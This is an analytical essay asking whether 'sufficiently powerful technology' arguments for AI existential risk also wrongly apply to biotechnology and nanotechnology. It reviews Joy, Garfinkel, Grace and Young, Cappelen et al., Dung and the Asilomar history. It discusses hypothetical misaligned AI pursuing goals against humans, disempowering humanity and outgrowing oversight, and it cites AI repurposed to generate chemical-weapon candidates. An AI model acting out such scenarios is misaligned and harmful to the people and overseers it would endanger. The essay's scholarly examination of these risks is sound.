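# Do arguments for existential risk from "sufficiently powerful" AI prove too much about biotechnology and nanotechnology?

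## What is the argument from "sufficiently powerful" technology, and what would it mean for it to prove too much?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It includes outcomes that people survive, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A global catastrophe is a very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, and the fourteenth-century Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of it. Neither was existential, because the societies they struck recovered. Showing that a technology could kill hundreds of millions of people is much easier than showing that it could leave nobody able to rebuild.

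Lists of human-made existential risks usually include artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nanotechnology. AI means computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. The worry about extinction from AI centres on superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work, and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

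Biotechnology is the alteration and construction of living things and their parts. It has produced human insulin for medical use and better treatments for AIDS. The corresponding worry is an engineered pandemic, which starts when someone releases a deliberately modified or constructed organism, on purpose or by accident.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for machines that would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and the nanomaterials in today's coatings and sunscreens are a different technology. People have feared that a tiny machine would endlessly copy itself, using whatever surrounds it as material.

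### The power argument

Some arguments that AI is an existential risk depend on details such as how AI systems learn, what goals they might acquire, and how they would behave under supervision. Others rest on little more than the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and that nobody can guarantee we will control it. This second kind of argument can be stated for any technology T in four steps.

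1. If T becomes sufficiently powerful, it can end humanity.
2. T will probably become that powerful.
3. Control of T is not assured.
4. So T is an existential risk.

This is the power argument. The level of capability at which T counts as "sufficiently powerful" is the threshold.

If T is AI, the argument is that a sufficiently capable system could end humanity, developers will probably build one, nobody knows for certain how to control it, and so AI is an existential risk. If T is biotechnology, a sufficiently advanced laboratory could make a pathogen that kills everyone, laboratories are moving toward that capability, and no government can guarantee that every laboratory is safe. If T is molecular nanotechnology, a sufficiently capable self-copying machine could consume what people need to live, engineers will probably learn to make one, and no one can guarantee that all the copies will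 stay contained. The argument reads as naturally in all three cases, and none of its four steps refers to intelligence or any other property that distinguishes a computer program from a virus.

The substitution is easy largely because of the phrase "sufficiently powerful". If it just means "powerful enough to end humanity", step (1) is true by definition, and it is as true of electricity or kites as it is of AI. Step (1) makes a claim about the world only when someone defines the threshold in other terms, such as a machine that can copy itself in the open air, or an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. It could then be false, because a technology that meets the threshold might be unable to end humanity.

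"Not assured" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has an 80 per cent chance of crossing its threshold. The overall risk is 20 per cent if the chance of a fatal loss of control after that is one in four, but 0.008 per cent if it is one in ten thousand. Control is "not assured" in both cases, and the power argument does not distinguish between them. Its steps support its conclusion if "existential risk" means any chance above zero. But people who call AI an existential risk generally mean a chance large enough to demand action, and to show that, the argument must include an estimate of the probability, or at least a reason to think it is not tiny.

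Critics of AI-risk arguments have raised the generality objection, which is that the power argument applies equally to technologies we do not regard as existential risks and therefore proves too much.

### What "proving too much" means

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also supports a conclusion that is false, or that the person arguing rejects. *Proving Too Much*, a LessWrong essay by Scott Alexander, gives the example of someone who tells an atheist that he can't be an atheist because God's existence can't be disproved. Bigfoot's existence can't be disproved either, so by the same reasoning nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. This reply leaves open whether God exists, and shows only that the lack of a disproof is not enough to rule out disbelief.

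In the original version of the post, Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), Alexander valued the move because it can quickly refute a complicated argument without anyone having to sort out its axioms. But a critic who succeeds this way has shown that something is wrong with the argument without identifying what it is.

In *On Proving Too Much*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi separates three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. The critic might mean that a premise is false, or that the argument's form is invalid, so that even true premises would not yield the conclusion. The weakest claim is that the premises lend some support to the conclusion but do not settle it. His examples include Anselm's proof of God, which starts by defining God as the greatest conceivable being. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same steps would prove that a perfect island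 exists.

All of these can be used against the power argument. A critic who thinks biotechnology plainly isn't an existential risk may say that one of the first three steps must be false of biotechnology, and therefore that one must be false of AI too. Mizrahi sets out the false-premise version this way, inferring a false premise in the original argument from a false premise in the parallel one. That inference needs more support than he gives it. "Biotechnology will probably cross the threshold" can be false while "AI will probably cross the threshold" is true, so the inference works only if the two claims rest on the same grounds. If someone expects dangerous AI only because technologies keep getting more powerful, then the failure of that reason in biotechnology counts against it in AI. But the biotechnology case is irrelevant if their reason is a record of measured progress in AI.

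The essay *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much* objects more broadly that the charge of proving too much applies only to the deductive part of an argument. Any valid form has instances with true conclusions and instances with false ones, depending on the premises, so finding one with a false conclusion is unsurprising.

Mizrahi's weakest reading suits the power argument best, because the argument's claims are already hedged with "probably" and "not assured." On that reading, the critic says that these considerations don't convince you that biotechnology could end humanity, so without further support they shouldn't convince you that AI could. This claim is modest and hard to rebut, and it is compatible with AI being extremely dangerous.

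Mizrahi quotes two nineteenth-century handbooks that differ on how bad the further conclusion has to be. Coppée, writing in 1850, required it to be absurd, while Gilbart, in 1857, required only that neither party to the dispute accept it. The difference doesn't matter in the argument about atheism, because nobody on either side believes in Bigfoot. It matters a lot here, because many people who worry about AI also worry about engineered pandemics. To use the objection against them, a critic has to show that the conclusion about biotechnology is false, not just that the argument leads to it.

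The objection therefore works only if the argument about the other technology uses the same reasoning and reaches a false conclusion.

### Three possible answers

The logic leaves a defender of the AI argument a limited number of ways out. Take biotechnology as the test case and consider these claims:

- Any technology that satisfies steps (1) to (3) is an existential risk.
- Biotechnology satisfies steps (1) to (3).
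- Biotechnology is not an existential risk.

These claims cannot all be true. The critic accepts the last two and rejects the general rule, and without that rule the argument for existential risk from AI fails. The defender must also reject one of the claims, but can choose which.

The defender can accept that biotechnology is also an existential risk, and deny that the argument proves too much. Philosophers say that "one man's *modus ponens* is another man's *modus tollens*", a saying that the essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains at length. *Modus ponens* infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", while *modus tollens* infers "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Two people can therefore agree that the premises lead to the conclusion, but one accepts the conclusion while the other rejects a premise. Which of them is being reasonable depends on whether the premises or the denial of the conclusion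 had better evidence to begin with. A defender who accepts the conclusion about biotechnology should explain how it could actually cause extinction. They may also have to conclude that technologies nobody has invented yet are existential risks, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has been willing to do in a general argument about technology.

The defender can instead show that a premise fails for the other technology. Perhaps no pathogen could reach every population, or molecular machines will never work as their proponents hoped. This answer keeps the power argument and its general rule intact. But some reasons for confidence about biotechnology also apply to AI. A defender who says that regulators and professional norms keep biology under control has to explain why the same institutions could not control computing.

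The defender's remaining option is to narrow the general rule by adding a premise that is true only of AI. This premise must name a distinguishing feature, a property said to make AI an existential risk that other powerful technologies lack. The usual candidate is that an AI system may be an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and adjusts them to obstacles, whereas a virus or a molecular machine has no plans. The feature must be real, be absent from the other technologies, and make extinction more likely. Even if it meets all three conditions, the defender has conceded that the argument needs more than the premise that AI is "sufficiently powerful and not surely controlled".

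A defender can give different answers for different technologies. They can consistently accept that biotechnology is an existential risk and hold that step (2) fails for molecular nanotechnology.

### Bill Joy's essay and its first readers

The habit of treating AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology together goes back to Bill Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He included machines more intelligent than people under "robotics", which is how AI entered the group. He comes close to stating the power argument when he writes that these technologies are "so powerful they can spawn whole new classes of accidents and abuses", as quoted in an advance news report reposted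 by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy.

Joy was concerned about more than the power of these technologies. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and an effort that only large governments could manage, while the new technologies would put comparable destruction within the reach of small groups or even individuals. They could also copy themselves, and The Register (2000), a technology news site, took destructive self-replication to be his main concern. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that replicates can grow from one copy to about a trillion in forty doublings, so the size of the disaster no longer depends on the size of the release.

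Joy's rule about self-replication is narrower than the bare power argument, since it leaves out electricity and the hydrogen bomb, but it fits his three technologies unevenly. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) summarised the sequence Joy expected: designer pathogens from college laboratories very soon, self-copying nanomachines at least one or two decades away, and finally robots more intelligent than us. In this summary, the danger from pathogens and nanomachines is runaway copying, while the danger from robots is that nobody can count on them to stay friendly, which would be a worry even with a single robot that never copied itself.

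Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement by humanity not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. Most of the first replies criticized this proposal. Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, was sympathetic to Joy. He agreed that people who develop technology have a professional duty to think about its social effects, but he wanted them to describe the benefits too.

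Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real and said he often defended Joy against people who doubted the technologies were feasible. He objected to giving up whole fields, which he thought would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also described a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Natural organisms carry their own instructions, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in this respect.

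Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a reassuring example. They copy themselves, but he estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of the networks they live in. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and answered that a lethal threat would draw a far more intense response. He may be right, but defenders of computer networks learned from a long series of outbreaks that everyone survived, and there would be no second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

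The philosopher Max More was harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. He also called it unethical, since billions of sick and hungry people stood to gain from the technologies. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which the stakes are so high that any minor precaution looks rational. Mizrahi lists the Wager among the standard targets of the charge of proving too much, because the same reasoning also supports belief in rival gods. Joy's argument could have a similar problem. More held that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people while malicious ones kept their weapons, and if so, the fear of extinction is also a reason to develop the technologies faster.

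More also declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered it an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. This is an early case of someone fearing AI while denying that biotechnology posed a comparable danger, but he gave no reason for the ranking.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could pick out the technologies to forgo. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that we cannot tell even in hindsight whether cars were good on balance, and Joy wanted such judgements in advance. Taken without limits, that reasoning also proves too much. It implies that governments could not have judged biological weapons worth renouncing, yet they agreed to renounce them in 1972.

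The reply that bears most directly on the power argument is *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), by John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for seeing the technology coming but none of the social forces that might restrain it. Futurists of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drastically slowed nuclear development. Genetic engineering had looked unstoppable a year before they wrote, but by 2000 consumers were boycotting modified foods and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

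This reply attacks step (3), but it supports less than Brown and Duguid wanted, because a boycott restrains a company that needs customers and does nothing to stop a small group that wants to release a pathogen, the case Joy had stressed. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) conceded that self-replication poses a profound challenge to society.

Brown and Duguid's argument was stronger when they took the technologies one at a time and asked how close each was to the danger Joy described. Futurists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. Brown and Duguid thought that simulations run by Merkle and his colleague Eric Drexler at Xerox's research centre showed that molecular devices were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a route from simulation to a working system, and that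 route is still missing. They also judged that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a robot with the learning abilities, linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since made that judgement out of date, at least for language.

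## Which arguments for AI risk does the objection hit?

Joy's first critics were responding to a single essay, but later writers have separated the case for AI risk into distinct arguments. The generality objection weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

The generality objection has had little systematic treatment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the three arguments against AI existential risk that they thought most popular in the media, such as the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today, but did not include the generality objection. It appears in a conference talk, in lists of counterarguments and in a reply to a philosophy paper, often in only a sentence or two.

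### Large effects and leverage

Ben Garfinkel gave the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* in 2018 at a London conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He examined what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument. Its premises are that the long-run future matters most, that technology will make the future very different from the present, and that AI stands out among the technologies likely to change it. The conclusion is that working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

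Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but thought the conclusion didn't follow. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet he found it hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development to make a lasting and foreseeably good difference. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today probably couldn't have done much to help. In Garfinkel's sense, people have leverage over a development only if it could turn out in more than one way and the outcome is likely to last and to be foreseeably good or bad.

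This is closely related to the generality objection. Garfinkel was criticising advice about what to work on, not a prediction of extinction. But the example of electricity is a problem for both, because you can't infer from the size of a technology's effects whether they include a permanent disaster or whether anyone can steer them.

One reader of the transcript replied that AI differs from the industrial revolution because there is a serious chance that an AI accident will kill everyone. This distinguishes AI from the steam engine, but it assumes what an argument for existential risk has to show. The same reader named nuclear war and pandemics as the only other risks on that scale, so the reply doesn't distinguish AI from biotechnology. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) ("x-risk" means existential risk), guessed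 that AI will develop faster than industry did. Power would then be more concentrated during the change, and people could influence the outcome more easily. This answers Garfinkel's point about leverage, but a sudden arrival of molecular nanotechnology would also concentrate power and make the outcome easier to influence.

When a questioner suggested that AI is inherently different because it solves problems, Garfinkel partly agreed. He said people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He didn't expect this to happen soon, and he doubted that anyone today could do much to shape the handover if it took a thousand years.

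Garfinkel's comparison of AI with other dangers is awkward for critics who use the generality objection, because they offer biotechnology as the danger that nobody considers existential. Nuclear war has almost happened, and he thought it would be hard to be more than 99 per cent sure that humanity would recover from one, which sets a minimum for the risk. He considered pandemics similar but found it difficult to set such a minimum for AI, so he thought the case for working on pandemics had a firmer minimum than the case for working on AI. He still regarded AI as possibly the most promising area, largely because so few people worked on it.

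### Ten arguments with another technology in AI's place

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives the premises of each argument and some replies. A simple way to test how far the generality objection applies to these arguments is to replace AI with another technology and ask whether the premises still make sense and have about as much support as before.

| Argument | Central claim about AI | With another technology in AI's place |
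|---|---|---|
| Large impacts | AI will change the world a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Fits electricity, biotechnology and nanotechnology equally well |
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic | Fits anything that gives people enough power |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves all sides worse off | Fits any technology that rivals race to acquire, including nuclear weapons |
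| Loss of control via speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to steer them | Fits any technology that would change the world suddenly |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and widen access to them | Fits anything that accelerates science, provided that other technologies are dangerous |
| Expert opinion | Median members of relevant groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of, say, 0.4 to 5 per cent | Needs a new survey of different experts |
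| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems | Partly fits biotechnology, since people used and improved organisms long before they understood them |
| Second species | AI will surpass the abilities that made humans dominant over other animals | Fails for pathogens and molecular machines, but could fit genetically enhanced people |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to more competent AI systems | Fails, because nobody delegates decisions to a virus |
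| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will skilfully pursue goals that are bad for humans | Fails for anything without goals |

The number of arguments that survive the objection is a poor measure of the strength of the case for AI risk. Grace and Young warn that several of the arguments describe the same route to the same disaster in different terms.

The objection hits the "large impacts" argument hardest. It has only two premises, that AI will have very large effects on the scale of human society and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Grace and Young reply that continuing to produce electricity also has very large effects, compared with stopping, yet nobody regards electricity producers as an existential risk for that reason. They add that the same reasoning might imply that nobody should ever leave the house, because small actions can also have large effects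 on the world.

In its longer discussion, AI Impacts, the research group behind the list, adds that nobody has said what counts as one "development". AI is a bundle of many technologies, and a bigger bundle has bigger effects. If AI as a whole counts as one development, then perhaps so does modern science, or the survival of farming for another year. Biotechnology is a bundle too, and someone can make it look more or less alarming by including or leaving out the production of insulin. AI Impacts grants that the size of an effect is useful for dismissing trivial matters, such as which jam to buy, but it is much less useful for comparing two things that are both vaguely big.

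A defender could accept the conclusion about electricity. Electricity did raise the chance of large risks, because nobody could have enriched uranium for bombs without it. But the defender would then have shown only that AI raises the risk by some amount, which could be tiny.

The argument from "human non-alignment" starts from the observation that people who agree about today's world might want very different things if they had far more power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian. Both may now work to reduce poverty. With almost unlimited power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would see the other's future as a radical loss. Even people whose wishes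 seem compatible could not both get what they want if resources were too limited. If one wanted everything to be red and the other wanted everything to be a cube, they would conflict if there weren't enough energy to do both.

Grace and Young reply that the same worry would arise about any other source of human power, which leaves no reason to single out AI. They don't claim to have shown that the danger isn't real. They also don't consider how much power is involved. A tractor empowers a farmer, but not enough to remake the world. The disagreement between the utilitarian and the Christian becomes catastrophic only at some very high level of power, and a machine that could build almost anything from cheap materials might provide that much power as well as AI could. The argument is therefore a version of the power argument in which the danger comes from the people who hold the technology,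 and it leaves the same threshold undefined.

The first premise of "Catastrophic tools" is that some non-AI technologies would endanger humanity if somebody developed them, so anyone who makes this argument already accepts the conclusion that the critic regards as absurd. Swoboda and colleagues describe one way this could happen, with AI helping malicious people make biological or chemical weapons. They cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Someone who thinks AI is an existential risk for this reason can't also dismiss engineered pandemics as merely a global catastrophe, unless they have some other weapon in mind.

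Substitution works least well on arguments about AI systems that make decisions or have goals of their own, though Grace and Young note that the argument from competent agents also seems to fit corporations. These arguments also contain more claims that a sceptic can deny. Nobody doubts that AI will have large effects, but Grace and Young list several doubts about the other claims. It is unclear that AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring dominance, since elephants are much cleverer than beetles and have not clearly dominated them. People don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task.

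Garfinkel met the same difficulty when he moved from the "big deal" argument to more specific ones. The risk that new military technology will upset the balance between great powers and start a war isn't specific to AI. An extinction-level accident with a misaligned system is more specific to AI, but he complained that the writing about it relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimization power" and on toy examples, such as a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Much of the technical evidence on how AI systems behave is more recent than his talk.

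### Two readings of "sufficiently powerful"

The threshold in the power argument can mean two things, and how much the generality objection weakens the argument depends on which one the arguer intends.

If "sufficiently powerful" means powerful enough to cause extinction, step (1) is true by definition, and almost everything a sceptic might doubt is in step (2). Step (2) becomes the claim that AI will probably be able to end humanity, and someone who could establish that would have little need of step (1). The corresponding claim about biotechnology has the same form but needs evidence about infection and immunity instead of computing.

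If the threshold is instead an independent level of capability, such as the ability to do all the cognitive work that people do, researchers can measure progress toward it without taking a view on extinction. Step (2) is then an ordinary forecast, and step (1) is a substantive claim. A sceptic can accept the forecast and still ask how such a system would end humanity, because being able to do any office job doesn't give a system a weapon that can reach everyone.

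On this reading, biotechnology needs its own threshold, which might be the ability to design and build any viral genome. Step (1) would then mean that a laboratory with that ability could build at least one genome capable of ending humanity. That could be false even if the claim about AI is true.

The power argument is weakest when someone uses both readings of "powerful" at once. They point out that AI systems are getting better at tests of reasoning and programming, conclude that AI will become extremely powerful, and then treat it as obvious that anything extremely powerful could end humanity. The test results support step (2) only if "powerful" names a level defined independently of the ability to cause extinction, while step (1) is obvious only if "powerful" means able to cause extinction. Because the word changes meaning between the steps, they don't combine to support the conclusion.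 One could argue in the same way that gene synthesis is getting cheaper, so biotechnology will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful biotechnology could of course kill everyone. Most people notice the gap in the biotechnology argument, and the generality objection is useful because it directs them to the same gap in the AI argument.

### The substitution in *AI Survival Stories*

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) contains an argument close to the power argument. Its first premise is "AI systems will become extremely powerful", and its second is "if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity". Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of humans' ability to control their own destiny.

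They use "extremely powerful" for systems with "the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival", which is the definitional reading. Their second premise is still not true by definition, because the definition guarantees only that a system can destroy humanity, not that it will. That outcome also depends on a failure of control, which enters the power argument at step (3).

Their evidence for the first premise includes scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers spend more on computing. This is evidence of progress toward human-level AI, an independent level, so they also need a reason to think that human-level AI could threaten humanity's survival. They offer two scenarios. In the first, human-level systems might improve themselves until they are superintelligent. In the second, millions of human-level systems might come to control large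 parts of the economy and its weapons, and competition with humans could end in destruction. The second scenario is a substantive version of step (1), but they mostly ask the reader to imagine it.

Substituting biotechnology for AI in the argument gives two premises: biotechnology will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Most readers will want to reject the second premise. If they accept the same premise about AI, they need to explain why the two cases differ.

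Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises fails. At least three have counterparts in biology. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, just as they might stop any laboratory from making a pathogen that kills everyone. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research, and governments could do the same in biology. Most of the precedents they cite for a cultural plateau come from other technologies, including chemical weapons, human cloning and nuclear power. In the oversight story, people detect dangerous AI systems and disable them, much as health authorities might detect an outbreak and contain it.

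The remaining story is alignment, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that keep it from destroying us. This has no direct counterpart in biology, because a virus has no goals. The closest counterpart is the goals of the people who could make one, and very few people want to kill everybody. Cappelen and colleagues' reasons for pessimism about alignment don't apply to viruses either. They expect companies to build AI workers that promote the company's interests against those of other people, and AI systems to compete with humans for scarce resources and control. So the generality objection works against their two premises taken alone, but it doesn't apply to the claims about AI's goals in their full case.

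By contrast, much of Cappelen and colleagues' argument against relying on oversight would apply to almost any dangerous technology. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and the argument covers a few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. If a technology had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance that it would do so within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The calculation is the same for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems will keep getting more capable and may outgrow old safeguards, but laboratory methods improve too.

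In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, Rory Svarc replaced AI with nation-states. States plan for the long term, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, the same features Cappelen and colleagues use to argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Svarc didn't think these features alone seriously challenge the view that extremely powerful states would spare humanity. He thought a serious challenge would need a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. He claimed only that the stated reasons were insufficient, not that states are safe, so his charge of proving too much is the weakest of the kinds Mizrahi distinguishes.

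Cappelen and colleagues gave two answers. One appeals to a distinguishing feature. They argue that states restrain each other through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and that humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence. The other accepts Svarc's parallel conclusion that, over thousands of years, there are serious risks of states causing an extinction-level catastrophe. Accepting this is consistent, but it makes the result less striking, because a great many things become existential risks over several thousand years.

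An argument that is more explicit about misalignment is harder to transfer. Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four premises:

1. It is practically possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, incentives and failures of coordination mean that somebody will do it.
3. Because alignment is a hard technical problem and many actors might build powerful AI, some of it will be misaligned.
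4. Disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of the goals that misaligned systems might have.

The first premise still makes sense if we replace AI with biotechnology. The second is weaker, because companies have a reason to build capable AI, which they can sell, but no similar reason to make a pathogen that kills everyone. The third and fourth do not apply to a pathogen.

### The same argument with different numbers

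The definitional reading relies heavily on step (2), so the probability in that step matters a great deal. If we ignore any danger from a technology that falls short of its threshold, its existential risk is the chance that it reaches the threshold multiplied by the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does.

Suppose that any technology that reaches its threshold has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If a technology has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its threshold, the risk is 16 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the risk is 6 per cent, and if it is 5 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. A person can therefore use the same argument to give 16 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for molecular nanotechnology without being inconsistent. But they need evidence for the 80 and 5 per cent chances, and the power argument doesn't provide it. They also need a reason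 to use 20 per cent for both, since losing control of a self-copying machine is very different from losing control of an AI system.

Cappelen and colleagues show how widely estimates of the risk can vary within a single argument about one technology. They multiply the chances that each of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 10 per cent chance of success gets a 66 per cent chance of destruction. At 50 per cent each, the figure is 6.25 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 0.01 per cent, so the most pessimistic of these estimates is 6,561 times the most optimistic. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent, they report a range of roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32, since 0.75^4 is 0.316.

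"AI Survival Stories" considers the strongly optimistic figures inappropriate for AI and concludes that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 per cent. It also counts as an advantage of its approach that sceptics bear the burden of proof and must explain how humanity will survive. But anyone could make the same demand about electricity. The sceptic would answer that electricity can't kill everyone. In the paper's terms, that is a technical plateau with a probability close to one, and nobody would ask for the other three survival stories. The demand is reasonable only where there is already some evidence that the technology could become capable of killing everyone.

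Without such evidence, someone might put each chance at 50 per cent, and four such guesses give a 6.25 per cent chance of destruction whether the subject is AI, biotechnology or kites. The result also depends on how many stories are on the list. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are happy to add a fifth, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If it too has a 50 per cent chance of success, the risk falls to about 3 per cent, below the 5 per cent they give as an example of a significant risk. An estimate for biotechnology has to start from what biologists know about how pathogens spread and kill.

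## Is it false that powerful biotechnology is an existential risk?

Critics who make the generality objection use biotechnology as an example of something that fits the power argument but plainly isn't an existential risk. The power argument is about what a technology may become, whereas most people would agree with the critics because of the biotechnology they already know about, such as the kind used to make insulin. The claim to test is that some biotechnology people could plausibly develop has a real chance of causing extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If that claim is clearly false, the critics have the absurd conclusion their objection needs.

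### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists have already faced one general alarm about the power of their field. In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA in a test tube. This recombinant DNA could carry genes from one species into another, and many people feared that it would produce hazardous organisms. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* recalls one fear, that *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, might become able to transmit cancer.

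In April 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg made three recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Scientists should temporarily stop the most dangerous experiments, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's main medical research agency) should set up a committee to write guidelines, and the field should hold a conference. *Science* published the committee's letter that July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

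About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that research on recombinant DNA should go ahead under strict guidelines. Almost all of them accepted that every experiment needed physical containment, such as a sealed laboratory, and biological containment, such as a host organism too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as laboratories gained experience and the feared disasters didn't happen. Recombinant DNA became a routine tool, and bacteria carrying it never caused the cancer epidemic that some had feared.

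A critic can fairly point out that, in this case, well-informed people thought a new technology was powerful and that nobody could be sure of controlling it, and their worst fears were wrong. The harm still didn't come after NIH relaxed the precautions, which is evidence that the precautions weren't what prevented it.

The history is weaker evidence about extinction. A cancer-spreading bacterium would have been a public health disaster, and learning that it was never a danger doesn't tell you much about whether some other organism could end humanity. Experiments in the following decades also tested only organisms that people knew how to make. And NIH could relax its rules safely because the evidence came gradually, from many contained experiments that let scientists see what happened and adjust. That way of learning depends on being able to survive the first serious mistake.

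Asilomar also bears on step (3) of the power argument, the claim that control is not assured. It shows that scientists can restrain themselves, at least when they want to be careful and the pause is short. Governments have a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then kept a vast weapons programme going for almost twenty years.

The convention still has no effective way to check whether its members comply. David Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics* (2023) explains why this is so hard to fix. Large countries fear that inspectors will expose commercial and military secrets. Smaller ones fear that accusations will become a pretext for sanctions or war, as they did in Iraq. A decade-long effort to strengthen the convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the resulting draft. Thorstad was criticising people who write as if a bigger budget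 would solve the problem, but his account also supports step (3) for biotechnology.

### Could an engineered pandemic kill everyone?

The more doubtful step is (1), that sufficiently powerful biotechnology can end humanity. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued that an engineered pandemic might do so, though they thought the probability was low. They first gave reasons for doubt. The disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection, cures and other countermeasures. Evolution may also limit the danger, because there is often a trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads.

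Millett and Snyder-Beattie answered that these reasons don't rule extinction out. Disease has wiped out other species, mostly amphibians but also a species of rat on Christmas Island. It has nearly wiped out some human populations, including the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98 per cent of their population after European diseases arrived. No existing disease combines the worst levels of deadliness, spread and resistance to treatment, but some come close to the worst level of one of these traits. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached virtually every community on Earth. Natural evolution probably wouldn't combine these traits, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that people might eventually be able to.

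I don't need much arithmetic to see the limits of the historical examples.

The rat lived on one small island, while people live on every continent. Even among the Western Abenaki about 2 per cent survived, and 2 per cent of today's eight billion people is 160 million. The fact that each dangerous trait exists somewhere also doesn't show that one organism could have them all, since the trade-offs that sceptics mention are between those traits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a global pandemic caused by laboratory research would become an existential catastrophe, and called the figure "somewhat arbitrary". They had no specific account of how the pandemic would wipe out humanity.

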